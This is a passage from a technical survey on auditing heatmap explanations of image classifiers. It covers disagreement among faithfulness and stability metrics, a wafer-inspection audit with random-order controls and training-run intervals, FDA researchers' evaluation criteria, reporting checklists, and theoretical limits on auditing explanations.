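Klein and colleagues grouped the metrics into faithfulness, stability and compactness, and tested whether the metrics in each group gave an explainer similar ranks. An explainer passed a test if its ranks were significantly less spread out than random ones at a 10% threshold, so random rankings would pass about one test in ten. For photographs, occlusion (which slides a blank square over the image), Score-CAM and two gradient-based explainers passed only about 27% of the tests. Three explainers from the SHAP family, which approximate Shapley values,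 passed a large majority. The disagreement was similar for every network and dataset, so an auditor can't expect to avoid it by choosing a different model.

LATEC recommends ranking explainers by a large set of metrics and reporting both the average and the standard deviation of the ranks. The standard deviation shows when metrics disagree about an explainer, which the average hides. The average also gives extra weight to an idea that several metrics share. Pixel flipping, region perturbation and deletion all remove the most important areas first, so LATEC's average counts this idea three times.

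Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, searched for redundant metrics of this kind. They applied 14 metrics to nine explainers and three dummy maps that don't depend on the model, using 2,000 images from ImageNet and 2,000 from CIFAR-10. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of maps that two metrics put in the same order:

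tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs, if there are no ties

Twelve maps form 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 means that the metrics disagree about roughly three pairs.

| Metrics compared | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index and entropy | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Maximum and average sensitivity | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
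| Scrambling the weights and switching the class | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Two forms of faithfulness correlation | 0.82 | 0.73 | not significant |

An auditor gains little by reporting both metrics in either of the top two rows. The faithfulness metrics were much less consistent, and no pair of them agreed significantly in all three settings. Metrics from different groups showed no significant agreement on either ImageNet network. But the study used only 12 maps and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, so it could easily have missed moderate agreement. The results also show that a map that explains nothing can score well on some metrics.

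Vandersmissen and Oramas compared metrics on individual ImageNet photographs, one explainer at a time. Insertion and deletion had correlations between −0.64 and −0.72, which they interpreted as opposite notions of a good explanation. But differences between photographs could also produce a negative correlation, even if the two metrics ranked the explainers identically. If a network is very confident about a photograph, its score may stay high for most of both tests. The area under both curves is then large, which is good on insertion but bad on deletion.

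Vandersmissen and Oramas's blurring experiment is better evidence of a real conflict between insertion and deletion, because it changes only the heatmaps. Blurring the integrated gradients heatmaps improved the insertion area from 0.500 to 0.550 but worsened the deletion area from 0.059 to 0.134. For SmoothGrad, the insertion area improved from 0.387 to 0.565, while the deletion area got slightly worse, from 0.101 to 0.109. Pointing game results hardly changed, and their correlations with insertion and deletion were all close to zero. Vandersmissen and Oramas advise against using the pointing game to judge explanations. That advice is sound for faithfulness, but the pointing game can still be used to measure plausibility.

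### From convolutional networks to transformers

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested whether results for convolutional networks also hold for transformers. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, evaluated 11 explainers with six metrics on ImageNet and ten collections of medical images. The models were ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, a standard vision transformer, and the image part of CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions. SmoothGrad ranked first overall on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on the standard transformer. Grad-CAM ranked first on the standard transformer, and Occlusion ranked first on CLIP. Rankings also varied with the type of image. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's average rank across the metrics was 2.67 for ImageNet photographs and 7.78 for CT scans.

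They also found that more faithful explainers were not reliably more stable. Explainers with low infidelity often had high sensitivity, and vice versa, so an auditor can't infer one property from the other. But the infidelity values were all very similar, while the sensitivity values differed by a factor of almost ten. Infidelity varied too little to track sensitivity closely, so the result may depend partly on using infidelity to measure faithfulness.

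Occlusion's stability score on ResNet-50, a sensitivity of exactly zero, needs checking before anyone relies on it. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the zero to Occlusion's fixed, non-random sliding window, but the same window gave sensitivities of 0.467 on the standard transformer and 0.494 on CLIP, so the window alone can't explain it.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explainers on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with boxes drawn around objects. It ranked the explainers on each network by the pointing game, which measures how often an explanation's peak falls inside the object's box. The correlation between rankings, averaged over every pair of networks, was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM scored 98% on ResNet-50 but only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that needs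 less computation. A random point would have scored about 61%.

That chance level is high because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average. When explainers were scored by mass share within exact outlines, chance was 18% and no explainer exceeded 60% on any network. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks by this measure. Grad-CAM's lead in the pointing game was therefore partly due to the large boxes.

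Average faithfulness correlations were all between −0.072 and 0.085, and a test found no consistent differences in the explainers' ranks across the eight networks (p = 0.57). Nishankar and colleagues describe the values as statistical noise, but the test doesn't rule out differences between explainers on a particular network. Values for individual images had a standard deviation of about 0.23, so an average over 1,000 images should have a standard error of about 0.007. On one network, two explainers averaged −0.047 and 0.085, a much larger gap than chance would normally produce.

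The settings may also explain the low values. Each measurement altered sets of 224 features, which is less than half a percent of the image if each feature is one pixel. Removing so few scattered pixels barely affects most scores. The paper limits its conclusion to these settings, which use a library's default set size but 20 random sets per image instead of the default 100.

Averages can also hide a few extreme images. When Nishankar and colleagues measured the stability of Grad-CAM++ on 100 images with a standard transformer, the median maximum sensitivity was 2.0, the mean was 18.1 and the highest value was 523. That one image contributed more than a quarter of the mean. An auditor who reported only the mean could get a very different result from another 100 images.

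### Measurement error or different properties

Metrics may disagree because they measure the same property with a lot of error, or because they measure different properties. Larger samples and better test conditions should reduce disagreement caused by random error, but if the metrics measure different properties, some disagreement should remain however many images the tester uses.

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tested whether faithfulness metrics err because they create images unfamiliar to the model. They trained ResNet-50 networks on masked and blurred images as well as ordinary ones, so that the altered images would be familiar. The study covered 12 explainers, eight metrics and five datasets, including birds, cars and human embryos. Alpha rose by 0.06 on average, and by 0.08 when they also trained on images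 with adversarial noise and used a training rule that reduces overconfidence.

The effect varied widely between metrics. On the car photographs, training with altered images and the rule against overconfidence raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for a version of average drop that keeps the unimportant regions, but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.50 for ordinary average drop. Gomez and Mouchère therefore provide good evidence that unfamiliar images cause some of the inconsistency, but not that they cause most of it. The retrained networks may also be easier to explain than the originals. An auditor can't use this remedy, because the product contains the original network.

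Good evidence also suggests that the metrics measure different properties. Stassin and colleagues found conflicts between faithfulness metrics after averaging over 2,000 images, which should have removed most random error. Blurring the heatmaps moved insertion and deletion in opposite directions, as expected if each gives better scores to a different kind of heatmap. The conflicts in the four-patch image and the argument by Shanklin and colleagues support the same conclusion.

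Both explanations are probably right, but for different kinds of disagreement. When one metric ranks the explainers differently from image to image, the cause must be error or real variation in how well the explainers work on different images, because only one metric is involved. When two metrics give different rankings after averaging over thousands of images, random error is unlikely to be the main cause.

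Random error is easier to check for than systematic error. If a vendor blames noise for a conflict between two metrics, the auditor can test many more images and see whether the conflict disappears. Repeating the test won't reveal systematic error. For example, a black fill that lowers the score wherever the tester puts it will distort every repetition in the same way, and the result can look like a real difference between two metrics. Changing the fill or using a known-answer test might reveal the error.

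## Carrying out an audit step by step

An audit of explanations can follow seven steps. The auditor should complete the first four before seeing any explanation scores:

1. State what the explanation claims and who will use it.
2. Check the model's accuracy.
3. Choose metrics that test the claim.
4. Set the controls: a random order, a second explainer and a second fill.
5. Compute the results, with intervals over images and over training runs.
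6. Diagnose any failure.
7. Decide whether to show the explanation to users.

Jia, Zhao and Li followed a similar sequence in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, a study of semiconductor wafer inspection. They used a public benchmark and research models rather than auditing a factory's system. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have proposed another procedure, for medical images, and tried most of it on synthetic mammograms.

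### The claim and the model's accuracy

A wafer is a disc of silicon that holds many chips, and a wafer map shows which of them passed or failed testing. The benchmark, WM-811K, contains 811,457 maps, of which people have labelled 172,950 with one of nine classes, such as "scratch", "edge ring" or "none". An engineer might use a heatmap to check that a classifier responds to the failed chips and not to a fixed position on the wafer. The auditor would then test whether the classifier's label depends on the highlighted chips.

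The choice of tests also depends on how the heatmap is used. Jia and colleagues consider deletion and insertion most relevant when software uses the heatmap to select a region for reinspection, but give more weight to stability when operators compare heatmaps of similar wafers.

About 85% of the labelled maps belong to the class "none", so a program that always answered "none" would be about 85% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of correct answers in each class, would be only 11%. The researchers also kept all wafers from each production lot in the same part of the data. Wafers from the same lot tend to share defects, so a random split would have let the models do well on the test by recognising the lot.

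| Model | Type | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | Convolutional | 96.2% | 90.1% |
| ResNet18 with CBAM | Convolutional, with added attention modules | 95.7% | 90.1% |
| Swin-Tiny | Transformer with attention inside small windows | 95.3% | 82.2% |
| ViT-Tiny | Transformer with attention across the whole image | 92.8% | 79.9% |

The best and worst models differ by about three points in accuracy and ten in balanced accuracy. A faithful heatmap may help a developer find faults in a weak classifier, but it doesn't make the classifier's answers safer to use, so an auditor needs these figures first.

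### Metrics and controls

Deletion suits the claim about wafers because that claim is about dependence. Jia and colleagues also measured insertion and stability. They used 198 test maps per trained network, 22 from each class, and tracked the score of the network's predicted class. They used zero as the fill value, which these maps also use for the area outside the wafer. Setting a chip to zero is therefore a more natural form of removal than blacking out a patch of skin, although real wafers don't have holes in the middle.

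Attention rollout produced the heatmaps for ViT-Tiny, and Grad-CAM produced them for the other three models. The controls were a random deletion order, RISE with 4,000 masks per image, and blur as a second way to fill deleted regions. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for one training run of each model, and lower values are better.

| Model and its explainer | Zero fill | Random order, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Blur |
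|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Attention rollout beats a random order by 0.259. Grad-CAM beats it by only 0.035 on Swin-Tiny and 0.012 on ResNet18, and does worse than random on DenseNet121. Without this comparison, an auditor might have called Grad-CAM's results mediocre, when on the two convolutional networks they are no better than chance.

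RISE brought all four models to about 0.1 on this deletion test, though it had an advantage because both set pixels to zero. But no explainer could reach 0.091 on ResNet18 unless removing a fairly small set of pixels sharply lowered the model's score. The convolutional networks' evidence was therefore concentrated enough for a heatmap to show, and Grad-CAM missed it.

With blur, both convolutional networks moved ahead of both transformers. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small cluster of failed chips leaves it recognisable, which penalises a heatmap that pinpoints the cluster. That is plausible, but the paper gives no random-order result for blur, so nobody can tell whether ResNet18's 0.559 is good or whether all four heatmaps do no better than chance with this fill. Each fill needs its own random-order result as a baseline.

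### Intervals over images and training runs

Jia and colleagues trained each model three times from different random starting points, which gave 594 deletion measurements per model. To get 95% intervals, they resampled these measurements 2,000 times and recorded how much the average varied. The intervals show how much the result depends on which maps were tested. As the paper acknowledges, they don't fully reflect differences between training runs, because the 594 measurements come from only three trained networks.

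An interval over training runs uses just the three averages:

interval = mean ± 4.30 · s/√3

Here s is the standard deviation of the three averages, and 4.30 is the multiplier from the t distribution for three values. ViT-Tiny's averages were 0.221, 0.223 and 0.188, so s is 0.020 and the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.26. The same calculation for the other models gives the last column below.

| Model | Mean deletion area, three runs | Interval over images | Interval over training runs |
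|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.211 | 0.192–0.231 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.413–0.450 | 0.39–0.47 |
| ResNet18 | 0.495 | 0.474–0.515 | 0.46–0.53 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.525 | 0.503–0.548 | 0.49–0.57 |

ViT-Tiny's lead is clear on both kinds of interval. Swin-Tiny's lead over ResNet18 is less certain than the intervals over images suggest, because the intervals over training runs overlap.

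The interval an auditor needs depends on the claim. A vendor usually ships one trained network, and the interval over images is enough for that network. The auditor needs the interval over training runs for claims about a type of model and for products that the vendor regularly retrains.

One Swin-Tiny run failed to learn the task, with a balanced accuracy of 23.4%, and the researchers disclosed that they replaced it with another run. The replacement is reasonable in a comparison of explanations, but in an audit of a product that the vendor retrains, the failed run would itself be a finding.

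### Diagnosing a failed heatmap

A programming error is the first thing to rule out when a heatmap does no better than a random order. Jia and colleagues checked that gradients reached the layer Grad-CAM uses in the two convolutional networks and that the heatmap explained the predicted class. In pilot tests, keeping the negative values that Grad-CAM normally discards did not materially change the models' ranking.

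The heatmaps themselves are a better clue. ResNet18's heatmaps showed nearly the same red blob in the upper left of the wafer for all nine classes. DenseNet121's also highlighted one corner, with little relation to where the chips had failed.

A coarse grid probably explains much of this. Swin-Tiny's last stage has only 2 by 2 cells for these 64 by 64 images, so each of its Grad-CAM heatmaps is built from four values. Standard versions of the two convolutional networks shrink an image by the same factor, which would be consistent with the blobs in the corners. With four cells, Grad-CAM can pick out a quarter of the wafer but can't trace a ring or a scratch. The study took Grad-CAM from the last stage of each network, so repeating the test on an earlier stage with a finer grid would show whether the method or the choice of layer caused the problem.

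### Matching the explainer to the model

As a broader explanation, Jia and colleagues propose that an explainer tends to be more faithful the closer it is to the mechanism the model uses to reach its decision. They call this the native-readout hypothesis. Attention rollout is close because it uses the attention weights that carry information to the output. Grad-CAM is further away because it reconstructs importance from gradients. Under the hypothesis, a finer grid also counts as closer.

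The two factors mostly vary together in the study, since the model with the most direct explainer also has the finest heatmap, at 16 by 16 patches. To separate them, the researchers tried two other explainers on ViT-Tiny. Attention from the last layer alone had a deletion area of 0.367, compared with 0.211 for rollout across all 12 layers. Grad-CAM had 0.492, no better than a random order. The researchers attribute roughly 42% of rollout's advantage over Grad-CAM to using attention directly and 52% to combining the layers, but they note that the split depends on the order of the comparisons.

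The Grad-CAM result may not support this conclusion. The paper's example Grad-CAM heatmap for ViT-Tiny is blank. This model classifies from a single summary token, so the final values of the image patches don't affect the score and their gradients are zero. If the researchers attached Grad-CAM there, it had nothing to measure. They report checking for non-zero gradients only in the convolutional networks. The comparison between one layer of attention and all 12 doesn't have this problem, but it concerns how to combine attention, not whether attention is better than gradients.

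Other results also count against a general rule. In the study of breast scans by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM had a better deletion area than attention rollout on a vision transformer, at least when it explained a single class. Grad-CAM also ranked first on a standard transformer in the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues. Running competing explainers on the same transformers tests the hypothesis more directly than comparing different models does. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) does this with Grad-CAM and a gradient-based version of rollout on four kinds of transformer, including Swin.

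Jia and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for any network that keeps a spatial grid to the end, including Swin-Tiny, and attention rollout for transformers with a summary token. This rule is a reasonable way to choose the first explainer to test, but it doesn't justify trusting the resulting heatmap, since Grad-CAM did no better than chance on two of the three wafer models for which the rule recommends it. The researchers describe the hypothesis as a principle of compatibility and don't claim that it identifies the best explainer.

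### The second dataset

The researchers repeated the audit on MVTec AD, a collection of 5,354 photographs of materials and products such as leather, metal nuts and transistors. People have outlined the defects in the photographs. The researchers took models already trained on ImageNet and trained them to separate good items from defective ones, with only one training run per model. The results cover 200 photographs of defective items.

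| Model and its explainer | Balanced accuracy | Deletion, own explainer | Deletion, RISE | Overlap with defect (IoU), own explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 91.9% | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 93.7% | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 94.4% | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 87.2% | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 |

Nearly all the results changed. Attention rollout went from best to worst, and RISE, which had been best on every wafer model, did worse than Grad-CAM on all three models. Finer RISE masks didn't help consistently. Jia and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet gave the models different internal features, and that ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy may have contributed. They acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations with their data.

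The fill may also be responsible. A blank patch on a metal nut could itself look like a defect, in which case the score for "defective" would stay high whichever pixels the tester removed. DenseNet121's results with RISE fit this explanation. The deletion area was 0.938 and the insertion area 0.937, so the score was high on average both as pixels were removed and as they were restored. Removing pixels in a random order and repeating the test with a second fill would help check this, but the paper reports neither for this dataset.

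ViT-Tiny's heatmaps overlapped most with the outlined defects but had the worst deletion area, so an auditor who measured only overlap would have picked the least faithful heatmaps of the four. Defect size also limited the overlap scores. The test marked roughly the top half of each heatmap, so a defect that covered 5% of a photograph could not score above 0.10.

### Deciding what to show users

Suppose a factory has to choose among the wafer models. The two convolutional networks are the most accurate, but their Grad-CAM heatmaps are no better than chance. Jia and colleagues consider these networks suitable when accuracy comes first, provided the heatmaps are accompanied by their faithfulness scores. Leaving the heatmaps out would be safer, because an operator who sees a red corner on every wafer may look there even if the documentation reports low faithfulness. User studies have also found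 that explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

The factory could still run RISE on disputed wafers after the fact, since 4,000 model runs per image is practical for a few cases. It should first check RISE with a fill other than zero. If engineers need an instant heatmap for every wafer, ViT-Tiny with attention rollout is the best candidate, but it would lower balanced accuracy by about ten points. The factory would have to weigh that loss against the needs of the inspection line, which explanation metrics don't measure.

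### The FDA researchers' four criteria

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a procedure for medical imaging with four criteria, to be applied in this order:

1. Consistency, which is their term for stability.
2. Plausibility.
3. Fidelity, which is their term for faithfulness.
4. Usefulness to the clinician.

The authors work at the FDA, but the article gives their own views and is not agency policy.

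Testing the criteria in this order saves money. An auditor can test the first three on existing images, and only explanations that pass them go on to the usefulness test, which requires a study with medical professionals.

An audit should test fidelity before plausibility. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that relies on patient information in the background of an image. A heatmap that highlights this information has low plausibility and high fidelity. It would fail at the second step of their sequence, although it reveals the kind of fault an auditor is looking for. Testing fidelity first would keep the heatmap, and its low plausibility would then point to a problem with the classifier.

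Starting with consistency is less of a problem, although it can favour heatmaps that are stable but unfaithful. On the wafers, DenseNet121's heatmaps had an average stability of 0.891 out of 1, higher than ViT-Tiny's 0.845.

### The test on synthetic mammograms

Lago and colleagues tried the first three criteria on 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. They trained a Faster R-CNN detector on lesions with a radius of 7 mm and tested it on lesions of 5 mm, so that it would make some mistakes. They compared two explainers. Eigen CAM highlights the main pattern in the network's feature maps, and Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network to see how much each contributes to the output.

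Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was, could produce the same breast with and without it, and could vary the radiation dose in ways that would be unethical with patients. As with other synthetic tests, the results may not carry over to real images.

The consistency test involved changing the dose and rotating the images. The heatmaps changed noticeably while the detector's accuracy stayed stable. One of the rotations was 50 degrees, far more than a patient would normally move, so a change in the heatmap there is less worrying than one caused by a slightly lower dose. For plausibility, Ablation CAM's heatmaps overlapped much better with the lesions than Eigen CAM's.

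The fidelity part describes several tests. One scrambles the model's weights, and another uses a transparent model, such as a decision tree, whose reasoning is known in advance. Two more remove features, either individually or one after another. In the experiment, the researchers scrambled layers and masked the most highlighted region, then measured how much the heatmap and the detector's accuracy changed. Masking Ablation CAM's region lowered the accuracy, but masking Eigen CAM's did not. This one-step deletion test is fair evidence that Ablation CAM had highlighted something the detector relied on.

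Changes in the heatmap are less convincing evidence of fidelity. In one example, masking the highlighted region changed the heatmap greatly but left the prediction unchanged, and Lago and colleagues count this as higher fidelity. In a deletion test, the unchanged prediction would count against the heatmap, unless the model had other evidence to use. Covering part of a picture would change even an edge detector's output. Lago and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can fall after such changes for reasons other than a change in the model's reasoning. An auditor who repeats the test should also mask a random region of the same size.

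Lago and colleagues did not test usefulness, which they divide into clinical relevance and interpretability. An explanation is clinically relevant if it addresses the task, so a heatmap for a breast density rating should mark the dense tissue. It is interpretable if a clinician without AI training can understand it. An explanation can have either quality without the other. To measure usefulness, they suggest having clinicians do the task with and without the explanation and checking whether they work better or faster with it. The clinicians should see the model's prediction both times, so that only the explanation differs.

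The FDA's later software, the *Vision Transformer Explainability Evaluator*, also does not score usefulness. It scores heatmaps for plausibility, fidelity and consistency. According to its documentation, it is in the FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog*. The agency has not qualified the tools in this catalogue as official development tools or evaluated their suitability for any particular use, so a vendor can't present a good result from one as FDA approval.

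### The scorecard and the ten-item checklist

Lago and colleagues also designed a scorecard to accompany a medical device. The descriptive half has four parts:

- An overview gives the explainer's name and type, a reference, and the software with its version.
- The context of use identifies the audience, the task and the model.
- A section on limitations and recommendations lists the method's assumptions and the cases in which it fails.
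- The validation setting describes how the tests were designed, including any user studies.

The other half gives the results for the criteria. The researchers also want the card to explain what each criterion means and how much weight it carries, to prevent incorrect claims.

Sarpong and Commey offer a more technical checklist of ten items, as a proposal and not an agreed standard.

| Subject | What to state |
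|---|---|
| The question | 1. The model, its training data and the score explained; 2. what counts as a feature, and how software alters the heatmap for display; 3. the baseline |
| The method | 4. What it means for a feature to be absent; 5. the path or sampling scheme; 6. which mathematical properties hold; 7. approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty |
| The evidence | 8. The result of a scrambling test; 9. at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric; 10. known failures that may apply |

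The second item is easy to overlook. Two products can use the same explainer and still show different pictures if one displays absolute values and the other sets negative values to zero.

The checklist makes a result easier to reproduce, but a complete report can still be hard to interpret. One of Sarpong and Commey's examples applies integrated gradients to a ResNet-50 image classifier. It lists a blurred baseline, 200 steps along the path, an integration error below 1%, and an insertion area of 0.74. The example has no random-order result, so 0.74 could be good or worse than chance. On the crop-leaf classifier discussed earlier, a random order reached 0.902. The checklist also has no entry for the model's accuracy or the intended user, though the scorecard includes the intended user. An auditor can use both documents and add the model's accuracy and controls such as a random-order result.

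Many published studies would fall well short of either. Fotopoulos (2026) reviewed 371 studies of explainable AI in cancer imaging and found that most emphasised visualisation over quantitative evaluation and that only 17.5% provided code.

### Results that belong together

Several results can mislead when they appear alone. The wafer study provides an example of each, with one from its second dataset.

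| Result | Report it with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | A random order with the same fill | Grad-CAM's 0.544 on DenseNet121 was worse than random, at 0.508 |
| Ranking of heatmaps | The ranking with a second fill | Attention rollout came first with zero and third with blur |
| Stability | Faithfulness | DenseNet121's heatmaps were stable but no better than random |
| Overlap with marked regions | Faithfulness | On MVTec AD, ViT-Tiny had the best overlap and the worst deletion area |
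| Faithfulness | The model's accuracy | ViT-Tiny had the best deletion area and the lowest accuracy on wafers |
| Average over all images | Results for each class | ViT-Tiny's deletion area ranged from 0.073 for "center" to 0.593 for "none" |

The last row matters for the heatmap's caption. A wafer map labelled "none" has no defect pattern to highlight, so a heatmap method that works well for a central cluster of failed chips may produce little of meaning on a normal wafer. The factory could show heatmaps only when the model reports a defect.

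### Why there is no universal pass mark

Neither group of researchers sets a passing threshold. Lago and colleagues say thresholds must be defined and justified for each application, because one task may need high consistency and another high fidelity. Jia and colleagues treat faithfulness as a property of the model, explainer and fill together, so a threshold for the explainer alone would have no fixed meaning.

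Suppose a regulator required a deletion area below 0.4. Attention rollout on the wafers would pass with zero fill, at 0.221, but fail with blur, at 0.693. On the breast scans, even a random deletion order with black fill would pass, at 0.355.

A margin over a random order is a better basis for a threshold because it removes some of the effect of the fill and the model. For one product, the vendor and the auditor could agree beforehand that the heatmap must beat a random order by at least 0.1 with each of two fills, and that the interval over images for this difference must exclude zero. Because 0.1 is not a standard value, they would have to justify it by the harm a wrong heatmap could do, which is greater for a missed melanoma than for a wafer an engineer inspects twice.

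## What an outside auditor can verify and what the rules require

An auditor can compare a heatmap with a random deletion order only if the product gives a score for each altered image, and many products don't give outsiders those scores. Mathematical proofs also show limits on what an auditor can learn from explanations, even with access to all of them. The evidence in this section comes from such proofs, which hold for any model that meets their assumptions, and from experiments on small research models, not from audits of products.

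### Metrics by level of access

The table shows the least an auditor needs for each group of metrics.

| What the auditor can obtain | What the auditor can compute |
|---|---|
| Heatmaps the product has already made | Entropy and Gini index; with outlines drawn by people, the pointing game, mass share and IoU |
| New heatmaps for altered images | Maximum sensitivity and other stability metrics; the mosaic test, if the auditor can choose the class |
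| A heatmap, plus scores for altered images | Deletion, insertion, AOPC, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, average drop, faithfulness correlation, infidelity |
| Gradients and internal values | Grad-CAM or integrated gradients as a second explainer; attention masking, if the auditor can intervene in the computation |
| Weights | Scrambling tests; comparison with random networks |
| Training data and the means to train | ROAR; intervals over training runs |

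An outside auditor can compute most faithfulness metrics without access to the model's internals. In practice, the product may show only a coloured overlay and a label. An auditor who knows the colour scale can still rank the patches by importance, which is enough for deletion and insertion. Infidelity also requires the heatmap's actual values, which the software may have rescaled for display.

Without a numerical score, the auditor can still count how many patches must be deleted to change the label. Suppose the four-patch model reports melanoma whenever its score is above 0.5. Deleting patches in heatmap 1's order changes the label at the second step, while heatmap 2's order changes it at the third. Heatmap 1 still does better, but the auditor can't tell whether the score fell to 0.49 or to 0.1.

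Scrambling tests are harder to replace. The vendor could scramble the weights at the auditor's request and send back the new heatmaps, but the auditor would have to trust that the vendor had done it.

### Checking explanations from ordinary use

Some outsiders can't submit altered images. A group of patients, for example, might pool their photographs, diagnoses and heatmaps to check whether the explanations are accurate. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data such a group would need. For a classifier f with two possible answers, the paper defines a local explanation at an input x as a pair (R, g). R is a region of inputs around x, and g is a simple classifier that should give the same answers as f inside that region. A gradient heatmap fits this definition if g classifies images by a weighted sum of their pixels, with the gradients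 as weights, and R is a small ball around the photograph.

They measure the quality of explanations in two stages:

local loss at x = share of the inputs in R for which g and f disagree

explainability loss = share of all inputs x whose local loss is at least γ

The auditor chooses the tolerance γ beforehand. If γ is 10% and 30 of 1,000 patients have explanations that fail for at least 10% of the photographs in their regions, the explainability loss is 3%.

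The auditor receives n inputs drawn at random, each with the classifier's answer and an explanation, and must estimate the explainability loss. Checking an explanation requires other inputs from the region it covers. If that region contains one photograph in a million, a collection of a million photographs will include about one from it, but estimating a 10% error rate takes dozens.

The decisive quantity is the locality λ, which is the probability that a random input falls inside the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditing method there is a classifier and an explainer for which the method fails at least a third of the time when

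n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁·ε))

Here ε is the error the auditor will accept in the result, and c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. For small ε, the required number of inputs grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The paper also describes a method that succeeds with a number of inputs proportional to 1/λ, apart from logarithmic factors, so auditing is feasible when the regions are large.

For images, the regions are probably tiny because images have so many dimensions. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate the effect of dimension with artificial data on three concentric spheres, where the classifier gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other answer on the inner and outer ones. Suppose an explainer uses a ball as the region and a linear classifier as g. At any point on the outer sphere, its explanation either has a local loss of at least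 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. This maximum share is one input in 19,683 for d = 10 and about one in 10⁴⁷ for d = 100.

These figures don't apply directly to photographs, which aren't points on spheres and vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. The paper argues, but doesn't prove, that the region where a pixel-by-pixel heatmap's explanation holds would contain almost no other natural images. The heatmap is so specific to its own photograph that the weighted sum it implies would rarely classify another photograph correctly.

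Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that people without access to the model, such as a collective of users, can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy. The only option they see is a third-party auditor with more access, possibly to the model's parameters or training data.

This conclusion is too strong for a clinic that can choose which images to submit. The proof assumes that inputs arrive at random, but the clinic can cover patches of one photograph and record each new score without waiting for similar photographs. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out this deletion test. However, the test doesn't measure the local loss, which concerns natural images, and its result depends on what covers the patches. The theorem also doesn't apply to Shapley values, because it isn't clear what region or simple classifier they correspond to.

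### What an honest provider's explanations can add

Explanations can save an auditor a lot of work if the provider answers truthfully. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) assumes this and calculates how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as pen marks on an X-ray.

To check whether a model uses a particular feature without explanations, an auditor can submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the answer in 1% of pairs, the auditor needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. With a linear classifier and a counterfactual explanation, one query is enough. The counterfactual is the nearest input with a different answer, and it differs from the original in the direction of the classifier's weights, so any feature that stays the same has a weight of zero. An anchor,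 which gives a box of inputs that mostly share the same answer, may in the worst case provide no more information than the prediction alone, although anchors did reduce the number of queries in the paper's experiments.

Image networks aren't linear, and a single counterfactual can mislead an auditor about them. Suppose the patches in the four-patch image can fade, and the label again changes at 0.5. For the full image, the nearest counterfactual fades the lesion and the ruler to 0.45 and background C to 0.64, and leaves D unchanged. The three patches it changes are the ones the model uses. For the same photograph without a ruler, the nearest counterfactual fades the lesion to 0.4 and C to 0.8, and adds no ruler. An auditor who saw only this second counterfactual could wrongly conclude that the model ignores rulers, so auditors need counterfactuals for photographs that contain the suspected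 shortcut.

### A limit on integrated gradients and SHAP

Even a truthful, correctly computed heatmap may not answer the auditor's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for explainers with two properties:

- Completeness, as described for integrated gradients, means that the values add up to the change in score from the baseline.
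- Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust them.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether small changes to a ruler would affect the score. Sensitivity here means the chance of detecting a model that responds to such changes, and specificity means the chance of clearing a model that doesn't. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. For any rule that relies only on the heatmap's values, the theorem gives

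specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule guaranteed to catch responsive models at least 90% of the time can't be guaranteed to clear unresponsive ones more than 10% of the time. Flagging 90% of models at random would do equally well.

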